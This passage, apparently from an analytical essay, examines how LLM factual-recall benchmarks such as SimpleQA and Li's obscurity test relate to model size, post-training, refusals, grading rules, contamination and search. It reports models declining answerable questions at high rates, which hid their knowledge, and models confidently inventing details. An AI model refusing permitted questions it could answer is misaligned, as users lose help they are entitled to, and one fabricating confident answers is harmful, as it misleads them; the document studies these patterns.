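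A model's score is the average of its accuracies in the seven tiers. Wrong answers and refusals earn nothing, and an answer that gives a researcher's field without supporting detail earns half a point. The revised results leave out 89 questions that Li found ambiguous or wrong.

### How closely scores follow size

Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open models from 19 developers, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

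score = 15.9 · log₁₀ *N* + 24

*N* is the number of parameters in billions, and the constant of 24 follows from the size estimates in the paper. The formula predicts a score of 24% for a model with 1 billion parameters, 40% for 10 billion, 56% for 100 billion and 72% for a trillion. It accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (*R*² = 0.910).

The *R*² is so high partly because the largest model has about 12,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. Models of similar size still differ a good deal in score. Li estimated each model's size from its score, using a line fitted to the other models, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the actual size. The 90% range extends to a factor of 3.2 in either direction, or about 8 points of score above or below the line.

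Li's choice of questions also improves the fit. Li dropped questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong, which favoured questions on which scores rise with size. Leaving individual models out of the fit does not remove this effect, because the same filtered questions remain. SimpleQA is a useful comparison because OpenAI did not filter its questions by model size. Size accounts for 90% of the variation in SimpleQA scores too, but Li had scores for only ten open models.

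For mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count predicts the score better than the number of parameters used per token (*R*² of 0.67 against 0.41, on 41 models). This makes sense if such models spread their facts over all the experts. However, the number used per token varies much less between these models than the total does, and a narrow range by itself lowers *R*².

Recall also depends on how often text states a particular fact. Among the Wikidata subjects with articles in at least 16 languages, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. Among the most obscure subjects, the two figures were 30% and 26%. Li's explanation is that thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge by name, but few give the year it opened. SimpleQA contains many questions about minor details of subjects that are not obscure.

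### How much newer models have improved

To separate size from release date, Li fitted a second formula to 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026:

score = *a* + *b* · log₁₀ *N* + *c* · (months since January 2024)

The coefficient *c*, the average monthly gain at a fixed size, was 0.13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Other researchers had reported a "densing law", under which models double their capability per parameter about every 3.5 months. If that held for obscure facts, *c* would be about 1.29, far above the interval.

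Li then repeated the analysis for four widely used tests, using the developers' published scores. GPQA Diamond has 198 very hard multiple-choice science questions. MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice exams that test a mixture of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects.

| Test | Open models | *R*² with size alone | Gain per month at fixed size (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | 1.99 |
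| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Li's test | 93 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

At these rates, models of a given size gain about 24 points a year on GPQA Diamond and less than half a point on SimpleQA. The two factual tests are at the bottom of the table, and the test that depends most on reasoning is at the top.

The SimpleQA figure is very uncertain because the formula's three constants are estimated from only ten models. Suppose that scores typically differ from the fitted line by 5 points and that release dates have a standard deviation of eight months. The confidence interval would then extend about 5.6 points a year in either direction, even if size and date were unrelated, so a useful improvement could go undetected. Developers also use different prompts and choose which scores to publish, and they publish SimpleQA results mainly for their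 larger models.

Li's own test gives much better evidence because it covers 100 models under the same conditions. Its confidence interval runs from a loss of half a point a year to a gain of 4 points a year, and a 4-point gain is equivalent to making the model about 1.8 times larger. The result rules out progress on obscure facts as fast as that on science questions, but modest progress remains possible.

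### The error in the first version

The first version of the study drew attention for estimating the undisclosed sizes of commercial models, including 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. Two outside researchers, whom Li thanks in the revised paper, reran the analysis and found two serious problems.

The first error was in the scoring. At that time Li subtracted a point for every wrong answer, so a model could score below zero in a tier. Li wrote that negative tier scores were left unchanged, but the code raised them to zero. This increased small models' scores most, because they give many wrong answers to hard questions. The fitted line therefore became too flat, and on a flatter line a high score corresponds to a much larger model. Without this error, a tenfold increase in size raised the penalised score by about 28 points instead of 15.

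The second problem was ambiguous or incorrect questions. The critics flagged 131 of them, many about researchers who share a name with someone else. Another asked for the highest peak in Bangladesh, but newer surveys point to a different mountain from the one in the answer key.

After correcting both problems, the critics estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 1.5 trillion parameters. Their 90% range was 0.26 to 8.3 trillion, so they did not consider this estimate reliable either. The corrections also loosened the fit, lowering *R*² from 0.917 to 0.815. The critics took the change in the estimate as a sign that such estimates depend too much on scoring choices.

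The finding about release dates held up when the critics controlled for developer and for model family, left out the thinking versions, removed the models that had defined the tiers, and tried both ways of scoring. The monthly gain always stayed within 0.4 points of zero. That margin, equivalent to nearly 5 points a year, is wider than Li's confidence interval but still far below the gain the densing law predicts.

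In the revision, Li stopped penalising wrong answers, so scores could no longer be negative, and began to report ranges. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. This is three times the critics' figure, although both are based on much the same answers. For Grok 4, a model from the company xAI, Li's estimate is 2.0 trillion, with a range from 0.6 to 6.3 trillion. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, gave its size as 3 trillion. That figure falls within Li's range, but the range is so wide that the agreement is only weak support for the estimate.

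The argument about SimpleQA depends more on the trend among open models, whose sizes are public, than on the sizes of commercial models. Li did the study alone, using a coding agent for the experiments and the writing, so other groups have good reason to repeat it with their own questions.

### Comparisons within a model family

Some of Li's results compare versions of a model with the same pretraining, which tests the effect of post-training more directly than a trend across developers does.

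Across 30 pairs of models with thinking off and on, thinking raised the score by 2.3 points on average, about as much as making a model 1.4 times larger. It helped in 18 pairs, and the effects ranged from a loss of 11.0 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a gain of 17.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. By Li's formula, that gain is equivalent to a twelvefold increase in size. In the sixth tier, DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 16.5% to 46.4%. Li attributes many of the losses to models refusing more often when they think, so the average probably understates how much thinking helps recall.

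OpenAI's more expensive "Pro" versions use more computation for each answer, but GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro scored only about 1 point higher than the standard versions. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 5.5 points higher than its standard version.

Additional post-training can also move the score by a few points. NVIDIA made Nemotron-70B by training Llama 3.1 70B further with human feedback. Llama was about 9 or 10 points above Li's line, and Nemotron was about 13 points above it. Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.1 as a post-training update of Claude Opus 4. With thinking turned off, Opus 4 scored about 51% and Opus 4.1 about 56%. Better recall or fewer refusals could produce gains of this size.

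Li also proposes testing whether two releases share their pretraining by counting how often they give the same wrong answer to obscure questions that both answer wrongly. Models with the same weights often make the same mistake, since a wrong year or name reflects accidents of their training. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro agreed on 56% of such questions, while the median for models from different companies was zero. Li treats agreement of 30% or more as a sign of a shared base model and agreement below 10% as a sign of retraining.

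By this measure, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 each had a substantially changed base model, but without thinking they scored between 68% and 72%, lower than GPT-5's 75.8%. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 gave the same wrong answer 89% of the time, which fits Anthropic's description, and Opus 4.1 scored higher. If Li's classification is right, a factual score can fall after new pretraining and rise without it.

These examples are only suggestive. The comparison of the two Claude models uses nine questions, and the others use at most a few dozen. The method also cannot distinguish a model trained from scratch from an older one with extensive further pretraining. A newer model may store more facts than its predecessor but still score lower because it declines to answer more questions.

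### Why size does not isolate the effect of post-training

Developers usually train larger models on more text, as Google DeepMind did with Gemma 3, so part of the 15.9 points that Li's formula gives for a tenfold increase in size may come from longer training. Larger models may also benefit more from the same post-training, because they have more stored facts to recall.

DeepSeek's two V4 base models provide a cleaner comparison because they differ greatly in size but were trained on nearly the same amount of text. The 25-point gap between them on SimpleQA Verified is evidence that size has a strong effect, although this is only one pair of models from one company.

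Release date is an even less specific measure, because almost everything about how models are trained changed between 2023 and 2026. Its coefficient gives only the combined effect of these changes. Suppose that in one year longer pretraining adds 3 points, post-training adds 2, and more frequent refusals take away 4. The measured gain is 1 point, and an observer might conclude that post-training does nothing. Li's test gives no credit for refusals, and many newer models refuse more often, so some cancellation is likely.

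The flat trend also fits poorly with the part of the common argument that says better pretraining raises factual scores. If it does, the cleaner data and longer training that developers worked on after 2023 should have helped models of a fixed size too, but they seem to have helped little with obscure facts. Among open models, a higher score has therefore been a better sign of a larger model than of a better training recipe.

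This trend may only reflect what developers chose to train for. Lin and colleagues trained a Llama model on synthetic text about Wikipedia, and the result, WikiExpert-8B, scored far higher on SimpleQA than the original model of the same size. Few developers of small models have had a reason to pay for such long training, since users can give a small model a search tool instead. The trend could change if such training became common.

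### Current scores

When Haas and colleagues introduced SimpleQA Verified in September 2025, the best F-score was 55.6%. Accuracy is never higher than the F-score, so no model they tested had an accuracy above 55.6%. By late November 2026, the best score was 94%, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page, which compares that model with others but does not show which model scored 94%.

The score is plain accuracy, measured with a prompt that tells models to guess. Epoch AI introduced this prompt in August after trying nine versions of the wording on 12 models. In the models Epoch AI retested, the instruction reduced refusals from an average of 15% of questions to under 1%. Epoch AI also withdrew its older scores, so the current ones should all come from the new prompt. Part of the rise since 2025 may come from the prompt, but the best models now answer nearly all the questions correctly.

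Other capable models are well behind. On the same page, Epoch AI lists 74% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47% for Claude Opus 4.6, both released in February 2026. Both score 156 on the index Epoch AI uses to combine results from many tests, so two models can be about equally capable overall and still differ by 27 points in factual recall.

AA-Omniscience, a test from Artificial Analysis, leaves more room for improvement. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software. An AI agent wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. Models receive an accuracy score and a net score, which is roughly the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The table shows the leaders in 2026 from three versions of the results page: *AA-Omniscience* in April, the September results, and *AA-Omniscience v1.1* at the start of November.

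| Date | Best accuracy | Best net score |
|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5, 57% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | GPT-6 Astra, 44 |
| November (revised test) | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 |

When Artificial Analysis revised the test, it removed questions that had become too easy. Most models now have lower net scores, so the November figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Some of Anthropic's results also involve a second model. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026) noted when Claude Fable 5 came out that it had passed 9% of the questions to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

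The net score also depends on how often a model guesses. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the original questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, in figures that Artificial Analysis published in September 2026. But it also gave wrong answers to 72.6% of the questions it did not get right, up from 63.6%. The calculation for the newer model is

67.2 − 0.726 × 32.8 ≈ 43.4

and for the older one

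65.4 − 0.636 × 34.6 ≈ 43.4

The newer model recalled slightly more, and its extra wrong answers cancelled the gain exactly.

GPT-6 Astra improved its net score in the opposite way. Artificial Analysis reported that month that it gave wrong answers to 51% of the questions it did not answer correctly, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. At 60% accuracy, such a change would raise a model's net score from 23 to 40 without any more correct answers.

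A model that excels at mathematics can still trail others in factual recall. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In September, it was not among the three most accurate entries on AA-Omniscience. Claude Fable 5, released in June, ranked third with 65%.

### Whether a score of 94% fits the size account

A rough calculation shows how large a model would have to be to score 94% through size alone. The scores of DeepSeek's two base models imply a gain of about 33 points on SimpleQA Verified for each tenfold increase in parameters. If a straight line continues from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 55.2%, the required sizes are:

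- for 74%, the score of Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 6 trillion parameters
- for 94%, about 23 trillion parameters

A straight line is probably too optimistic at high scores, because the remaining questions are the hardest. An S-shaped curve through the same two points, like the one Smith and colleagues used for academic references, still gives about 6 trillion parameters for 74%, but about 100 trillion for 94%.

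These figures are extrapolated from two models, which DeepSeek tested with a different prompt from Epoch AI's, so they should not be taken as estimates of any real model's size. But they make it doubtful that size alone explains the best score. Outsiders cannot check this directly because leading developers rarely publish the sizes of their models. Artificial Analysis notes, for example, that OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-6 Astra.

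Thinking, at least as DeepSeek uses it, does not close the gap either. A straight line through the two finished models' scores with Max thinking, 34.1% and 57.9%, reaches 94% at 22 trillion parameters, almost the same as before.

More intensive training on factual text could explain the high score, as Lin and colleagues' first experiment with a few thousand Wikipedia articles suggests. A model much larger than theirs could store more of these facts, and its developer could afford to rewrite all of Wikipedia many times. Size alone would not then explain the score, but the score would still be consistent with the view that models learn facts from text and not from rewards.

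Leaked questions are another possibility, because both versions of SimpleQA are public. Artificial Analysis guards against this in AA-Omniscience by keeping some questions private. Across 86 models, net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, so there is no sign that models in general benefit from having seen the public ones. SimpleQA Verified has no private set, so a score of 94% on it would be easier to interpret alongside the model's accuracy on questions its developer could not have collected.

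## What a rise in a factual score shows

A new model may score higher than its predecessor on SimpleQA because it has learned more facts, or for other reasons. These explanations predict different results, so a few extra runs can often distinguish between them.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model has stored more facts | Under the same conditions, it finds answers that the old model misses even in many attempts, and it also does better on fresh questions about equally rare facts |
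| It recalls stored facts better | It is right more often on the first attempt, but the old model nearly catches up when both get many attempts |
| It thinks for longer | The gain shrinks when both models get the same thinking budget |
| It refuses less often | The gain shrinks when both models have to guess |
| It used search | The gain disappears when the tools are off |
| Its training data included the questions | The gain does not extend to fresh questions about equally rare facts |
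| The tester changed the prompt or the grader | The old model gains about as much when retested in the new way |

### Better recall or more facts

Suppose an old model answers 40% of the questions correctly on the first attempt and 60% at least once in 64 attempts. A new model answers 55% on the first attempt. If the new model answers 61% at least once in 64 attempts, it has mostly become more reliable at giving answers that the old model found occasionally. If it answers 75% at least once, it has probably stored more facts.

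This comparison works only if both models have the same thinking budget. Lucky guesses can also distort it, especially when the answer is a year. An encoding test like the one in WikiProfile is a useful second check.

The difficulty of the newly answered questions is also evidence of where a gain came from. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, thinking helped most in the third and fourth of seven tiers of obscurity and didn't help in the seventh, the most obscure. We would expect this if thinking helps a model retrieve facts but doesn't add any. A gain on the most obscure questions is therefore more likely to come from new facts.

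### Making fresh questions

A model that has seen the test questions in training should do worse on new questions of the same difficulty. According to Li, making a new set takes only a few hours of computation. This involves drawing new subjects from Wikidata and the research catalogues in the same popularity bands, then sorting the questions by difficulty with the same series of models.

A fresh set of questions also needs to match the original in the kinds of facts it covers, not just in the popularity of its subjects. Li compared how often models knew each kind of fact with a prediction based on the number of Wikipedia editions covering the subject. Models did about 20 points better than predicted on the founding years of journals, but 22 points worse on the opening years of bridges and 31 points worse on the founding years of towns and other places. They would therefore score higher on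 a fresh set with more journals and fewer towns, for reasons unrelated to contamination.

Fresh questions also contain mistakes. About 12% of Li's harder Wikidata questions were ambiguous at first, such as one that asked when Putnam was founded without saying which Putnam. In a more varied batch of candidate questions, between a third and almost half of the most obscure ones failed a check against the web. A model can lose points on a new set simply because more of the reference answers are wrong.

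Researchers can correct for this by testing other models on both sets, preferably models trained before the original test came out. If those models lose 5 points on the new set and the suspected model loses 20, the extra 15 points need an explanation. OpenAI favored questions that were hard for GPT-4 when it built SimpleQA, so GPT-4 would be a poor choice for this comparison. A gap could also be due to chance, which could account for up to 4 points if a model scores about 50% on two sets of 1,000 questions each.

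### Changes in how the test is run

A new grader can raise the score of an unchanged model. When Haas and colleagues began to accept a range of values for numerical answers, the F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions. To find other weaknesses in the grader, they had the original version grade each response ten times with high randomness, then read the responses whose grades varied most.

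Some responses were near misses, such as 180 stars per hour when the reference answer was 200. In others, the model's answer was that the information did not exist or that a television series never gave the exact figure, which could count as wrong or as a refusal. A tester who has saved a model's old responses can easily measure the effect of a new grader by running it on them.

Published figures can also change after a release. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. Within about three hours, the model's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2%, and that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. Without any new model, these revisions increased the apparent reduction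 in hallucinations between the two models from about two-thirds to almost four-fifths.

A score can also depend on which company hosts the model. According to the news site The Decoder, Epoch AI tested the open model GLM-4.6 through 15 providers, and the model's scores on GPQA Diamond ranged from around 80% to below 40%. The causes included truncated responses, lower token limits than advertised and wrongly transmitted settings. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that developers' self-reported GPQA Diamond scores generally agreed with its own runs, so developers' figures are not necessarily less reliable than independent ones.

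### What happens when models have to guess

Epoch AI's August 2026 change to its SimpleQA Verified prompt shows how much refusals can affect a score. Epoch AI reports that when the prompt contained only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. The new prompt adds an instruction to guess, which includes the sentence "There's no penalty for being wrong".

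Haiku 4.5 therefore could not have scored above 18% when given only the bare question, or Sonnet 4.5 above 36%, however many of the facts they had stored. The new instruction could add only about 2 points to Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by removing refusals. A table of scores from the bare question would have exaggerated the difference in knowledge between these models.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compared scores on the original SimpleQA under two prompts. One contained only the question, and the other added that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should guess when unsure. The refusal rates for the first four models below are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty for errors, and may be off by a point or two.

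| Model | Refused, bare question (%) | Correct, bare question (%) | Correct, told to guess (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 71 | 71 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 49 | 50 |
| Grok 4 | 4 | 49 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33 | 37 | 46 |
| o4-mini | 2.6 | 20.6 | 20.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 63.2 | 16.0 | 21.8 |

The instruction cut GPT-5's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 from 12 points to 4 and put GPT-5-mini ahead of o4-mini, without adding any facts to the models' weights.

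Forcing a model to answer also shows how much knowledge its refusals had hidden. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered about an additional 62% of the questions, but its score rose by only 5.8 points, so roughly 9% of the additional answers were right. It had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. About 27% of Claude Opus 4.5's additional answers were right, assuming it stopped refusing almost entirely. It had withheld many more correct answers, although some of these were probably lucky guesses.

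Refusals can make a newer model look much less knowledgeable than an older one. On Li's test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. By Li's formula, a model would have to be about 22 times smaller to score that much lower. But in the fifth tier, Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for 3.7 Sonnet. In the questions about computer scientists, which made up about a quarter of the test, the prompt told models to say so if they did not know the person.

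Li attributes most of the gap to refusals, assuming that Sonnet 4 knows at least as much as its predecessor. That assumption is plausible, but the refusals do not prove it. Testing it would require making both models answer every question. When OpenAI introduced SimpleQA in 2024, it noted a milder form of the same problem, in which its o1 models declined more questions than its GPT-4o models did.

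### Why grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students facing a hard exam. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average. A model therefore scores best by always guessing, even if *p* is tiny.

If a benchmark deducts *L* points for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when *p*, the probability that the guess is correct, is greater than *L* / (1 + *L*). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point and 75% for a penalty of 3.

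The tendency to guess begins in pretraining. A base model learns to continue text plausibly, and after "was born on" a date is far more plausible than an admission of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on the error rate for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should give a false date for at least about 20% of birthday questions. The argument uses Alan Turing's result that the share of things seen exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next one will be new. The limit assumes a simplified setting in which the facts follow no pattern and the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text.

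Post-training could teach a model to decline such questions, but this may lower its scores. Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations from popular leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gives even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty. They also tested a safeguard on the four larger models in the table above. The model answers each question twice, compares the answers and declines if they disagree.

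When the prompt contained only the question, this lowered the accuracy of all four models. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36%, but its score with a 1-point penalty for each error rose from 2% to 21%. A developer that added this safeguard would report a 13-point drop in SimpleQA accuracy for a model that had lost no facts and made far fewer false statements.

Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline when the penalty is high. This would also make factual scores easier to compare, because a low score would less often reflect caution. A penalty that isn't stated in the question still changes developers' incentives, but the model can't adjust its answers to it. Artificial Analysis reported that only three models scored above zero when it introduced AA-Omniscience, which subtracts points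 for wrong answers. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and the models at or below zero gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

### Qwen3-235B's 42-point gain

In July 2025, Alibaba released an update of Qwen3-235B with the same number of parameters. Its model card compares it with the earlier version in non-thinking mode.

| Test | Earlier version | July 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
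| SimpleQA | 12.2 | 54.3 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 60.8 | 84.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 75.2 | 83.0 |
| GPQA | 62.9 | 77.5 |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics competition | 24.7 | 70.3 |

Size cannot explain this rise. The gap between DeepSeek's two V4 base models on SimpleQA Verified suggests that a model would have to be about 19 times larger to gain 42 points. In Qwen's table, a version of DeepSeek-V3 with nearly three times as many parameters as Qwen's model scores 27.2% on SimpleQA.

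Neither version of Qwen3-235B used its thinking mode, but a model can also reason in the text of its answer, and the rise on AIME suggests that the updated version may do this more. Such reasoning is unlikely to account for a 42-point rise, since even DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 13 points on SimpleQA Verified from thinking at length. Fewer refusals could have contributed, and forcing both versions to answer every question would show how much.

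The Qwen team reports "substantial gains in long-tail knowledge coverage" but does not explain how it achieved them. It may have trained the model on a large amount of factual text. WikiExpert-8B gained 16 points this way, and a larger model could gain more, so a real improvement of this size is conceivable.

Contamination is also possible. Epoch AI suspects it in Qwen3-Max-Instruct, a related model. The Decoder reported on a study which found that the previous generation, Qwen2.5, relied heavily on memorised problems for its good mathematics results. On newly generated problems, those models lost accuracy as the number of calculation steps increased. None of this shows that the July update was trained on SimpleQA, but the rise in its Chinese SimpleQA score doesn't rule that out, since that test is public too.

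Contamination and real knowledge can also occur together. Qwen3 Max scored 68.4%, almost the same as GPT-5.1, on Li's questions, which came out after the model did. It has therefore stored many obscure facts, whether or not its SimpleQA score is inflated.

Researchers could find out why Qwen3-235B's score rose fairly easily, because the weights of both versions are public. They could run both versions on new questions about equally rare facts and instruct them to guess. A gain close to 42 points would mean that Alibaba had taught the model many new facts without making it larger. A gain of 5 points would suggest that the training data included the test questions or text closely related to them.

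### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose 17.6 points, from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. More is known about this rise, and some of the rival explanations for it look weak.

Fewer refusals can explain only a small part of the rise. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score of 55.6% and accuracy of 54.5% imply that it declined only about 4% of the questions. Even if it had answered all of these correctly, it would have scored below 59%.

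Contamination also seems unlikely to be the main cause. FACTS includes another test of parametric knowledge, with 1,052 public questions and 1,052 private ones, all answerable from Wikipedia, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate on the combined set was 35% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, close to the 39% reduction on SimpleQA Verified. If the model had improved only on the public half, its error rate there would have needed to fall by about 70%. Separate scores for the two halves would be better evidence. Another limitation is that Kaggle, which keeps the private questions, belongs to Google, Gemini's developer.

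The remaining explanations for the gain are more facts, better recall or longer thinking. Google DeepMind does not attribute it to any stage of training, and Google has not published the size of either model or the amount of text it used to train them. The only indirect evidence about pretraining comes from the smaller Flash models. In Li's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash both got 15 obscure questions wrong but gave the same wrong answer to only about one of them, which suggests that Google had retrained the base model. If it did the same for the Pro models, new pretraining is a plausible source of the gain. But Google probably changed the post-training as well, and separating the two effects would require comparing many attempts per question with equal thinking budgets.

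### DeepSeek's 97%

LLM Stats, a website that collects published results, ranks DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp first of 44 models on SimpleQA with 97.1%, against an average of 37.8%. DeepSeek obtained this score by letting the model search for the answers. Wizwand's *Factuality on SimpleQA* lists 27% for the base version of the same model and 26.3% for the base version of its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.1. The finished model also had post-training, but no known form of post-training adds close to 70 points to a closed-book score of this kind.

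Developers reported all 44 scores on LLM Stats themselves, and the ranking lists a result obtained with search alongside closed-book ones. DeepSeek's model ranks first with search, so its position does not show that it has stored more obscure facts than the other models. A model with search can also find a public copy of the test that includes the answers, in which case its score does not measure how well it searches either.

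Such mix-ups are easy to make because developers now publish results mainly in press releases and blog posts. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) describes how developers highlight selected tests there. In *SimpleQA Scores Are WAY off*, phil111, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, objected to a SimpleQA score obtained with retrieval and asked for the closed-book score beside it. By this user's estimate, nearly every model scores between 80% and 90% when it can consult a database, so such scores hardly distinguish one model from another.

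### Knowledge and capability

A flat factual score doesn't necessarily mean that progress has stalled, though some people read it that way. A model can become much better at mathematics or programming without storing more obscure facts, as the comparison of Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 suggests. The developer may also have made the model more cautious, which can hide an increase in knowledge.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9% on Li's test, slightly below the 62.2% of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model several years older. Yet Li used Claude Opus 4.8 as the coding agent that planned and ran the experiments and wrote the paper, which GPT-3.5 Turbo could not have done. The low score is probably due more to frequent refusals than to missing facts, but either way it doesn't measure how well the model can write code.

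A high factual score is also poor evidence of reasoning skill. In Qwen's comparison table, GPT-4o scores higher than Claude Opus 4 on SimpleQA, 40.3% to 22.8%. But it scores lower on Aider-Polyglot, a programming test (45.3% to 70.7%), and on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles (8.8% to 30.3%).

Factual recall and reasoning still tend to rise together across models, since large developers usually improve size, pretraining and post-training at the same time. A person who knows only that a model scores 75% on SimpleQA can reasonably guess that it is large and recent, and therefore probably good at reasoning. That guess fails when a developer builds a model differently, as Meta did with WikiExpert-8B.

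### Tests that mix knowledge and reasoning

Most questions in MMLU and GPQA require both facts and reasoning, although these benchmarks are sometimes called knowledge tests. A chemistry question may require a model to know how a reagent behaves and then work through several reaction steps. If the model gets it wrong, the score does not show whether recall or reasoning failed.

Suppose that a model has the facts for a share *F* of the questions and can do the reasoning for a share *Q* of them, independently of each other. If it guesses among four options whenever either is missing, its score is

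*FQ* + (1 − *FQ*) / 4

With *F* = 0.8 and *Q* = 0.6, the score is 61%. If better reasoning raises *Q* to 0.9, the score rises to 79%. But it also rises to 79% if *F* rises to 1 and *Q* only to 0.72. The test therefore doesn't show whether the model improved purely in reasoning or mostly in knowledge.

Guessing also makes a rise in score harder to interpret. MMLU-Pro and GPQA have no "I don't know" option, as Kalai and colleagues point out, so even a model with no relevant knowledge will score higher on average by guessing than by not answering.

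Supplying the necessary facts in the prompt helps separate recall from reasoning. If the score rises sharply, the model was held back by missing knowledge, and if it barely changes, the problem was probably reasoning. Turning thinking off is less reliable, because thinking improves recall as well as reasoning. Reasoning seems to drive much of the recent progress on these tests, since scores for models of the same size have risen much faster on GPQA Diamond than on SimpleQA.

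### Whether stored facts still matter

If nearly any model can answer SimpleQA questions with a search tool, a developer may have little reason to spend more on storing obscure facts. Search can also find information about events after training, and it gives the user a source to check. For a user who wants to know when an album was certified gold, a small model with a good search tool is probably more useful than a very large model without one.

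Google DeepMind designed the search test in FACTS to be hard even for models with web access. One question requires adding the birth years of three boxers, whom the model must first identify from their opponents and the Olympic Games in which they competed. Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors on this test than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger improvement than on the closed-book test. Search skill and factual recall can therefore improve by different amounts. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, accuracy will never reach 100% even with search, because no one can find the answers to some questions.

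The main argument for stored facts is that a model must detect when it needs to look something up. That need is obvious in a SimpleQA question but not in many other tasks. In May 2024, Li asked GPT-4o about Hackergame, a security contest at a Chinese university. The model recalled that the contest existed but invented the names of its challenges. A model that produces false details this confidently may not search for the correct ones. A coding assistant is also unlikely to look up a software library if it hasn't learned that such a library exists.

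phil111 makes a related point about fiction. A story may depend on hundreds of small facts about a place or a period, and a model cannot practically look up each one as it writes. The same is true of conversation, translation and other work in which background knowledge affects almost every sentence. Searching also takes time and money, and some users run models without an internet connection.

Both sides are probably right about different tasks. Search can largely replace memory when a question names the missing fact, but a model with few stored facts is at a disadvantage when a task depends on many facts that nobody asks for. Better judgement about when to search could reduce that disadvantage. WikiExpert-8B and the Llama model it came from would be a good pair for measuring it, because they are the same size but differ greatly in what they have stored. Researchers could give both the same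 search tool and compare them on writing, programming and research tasks. They would also need to check that the two models reason equally well when the prompt supplies all the facts, because the extra training may have changed other abilities too.
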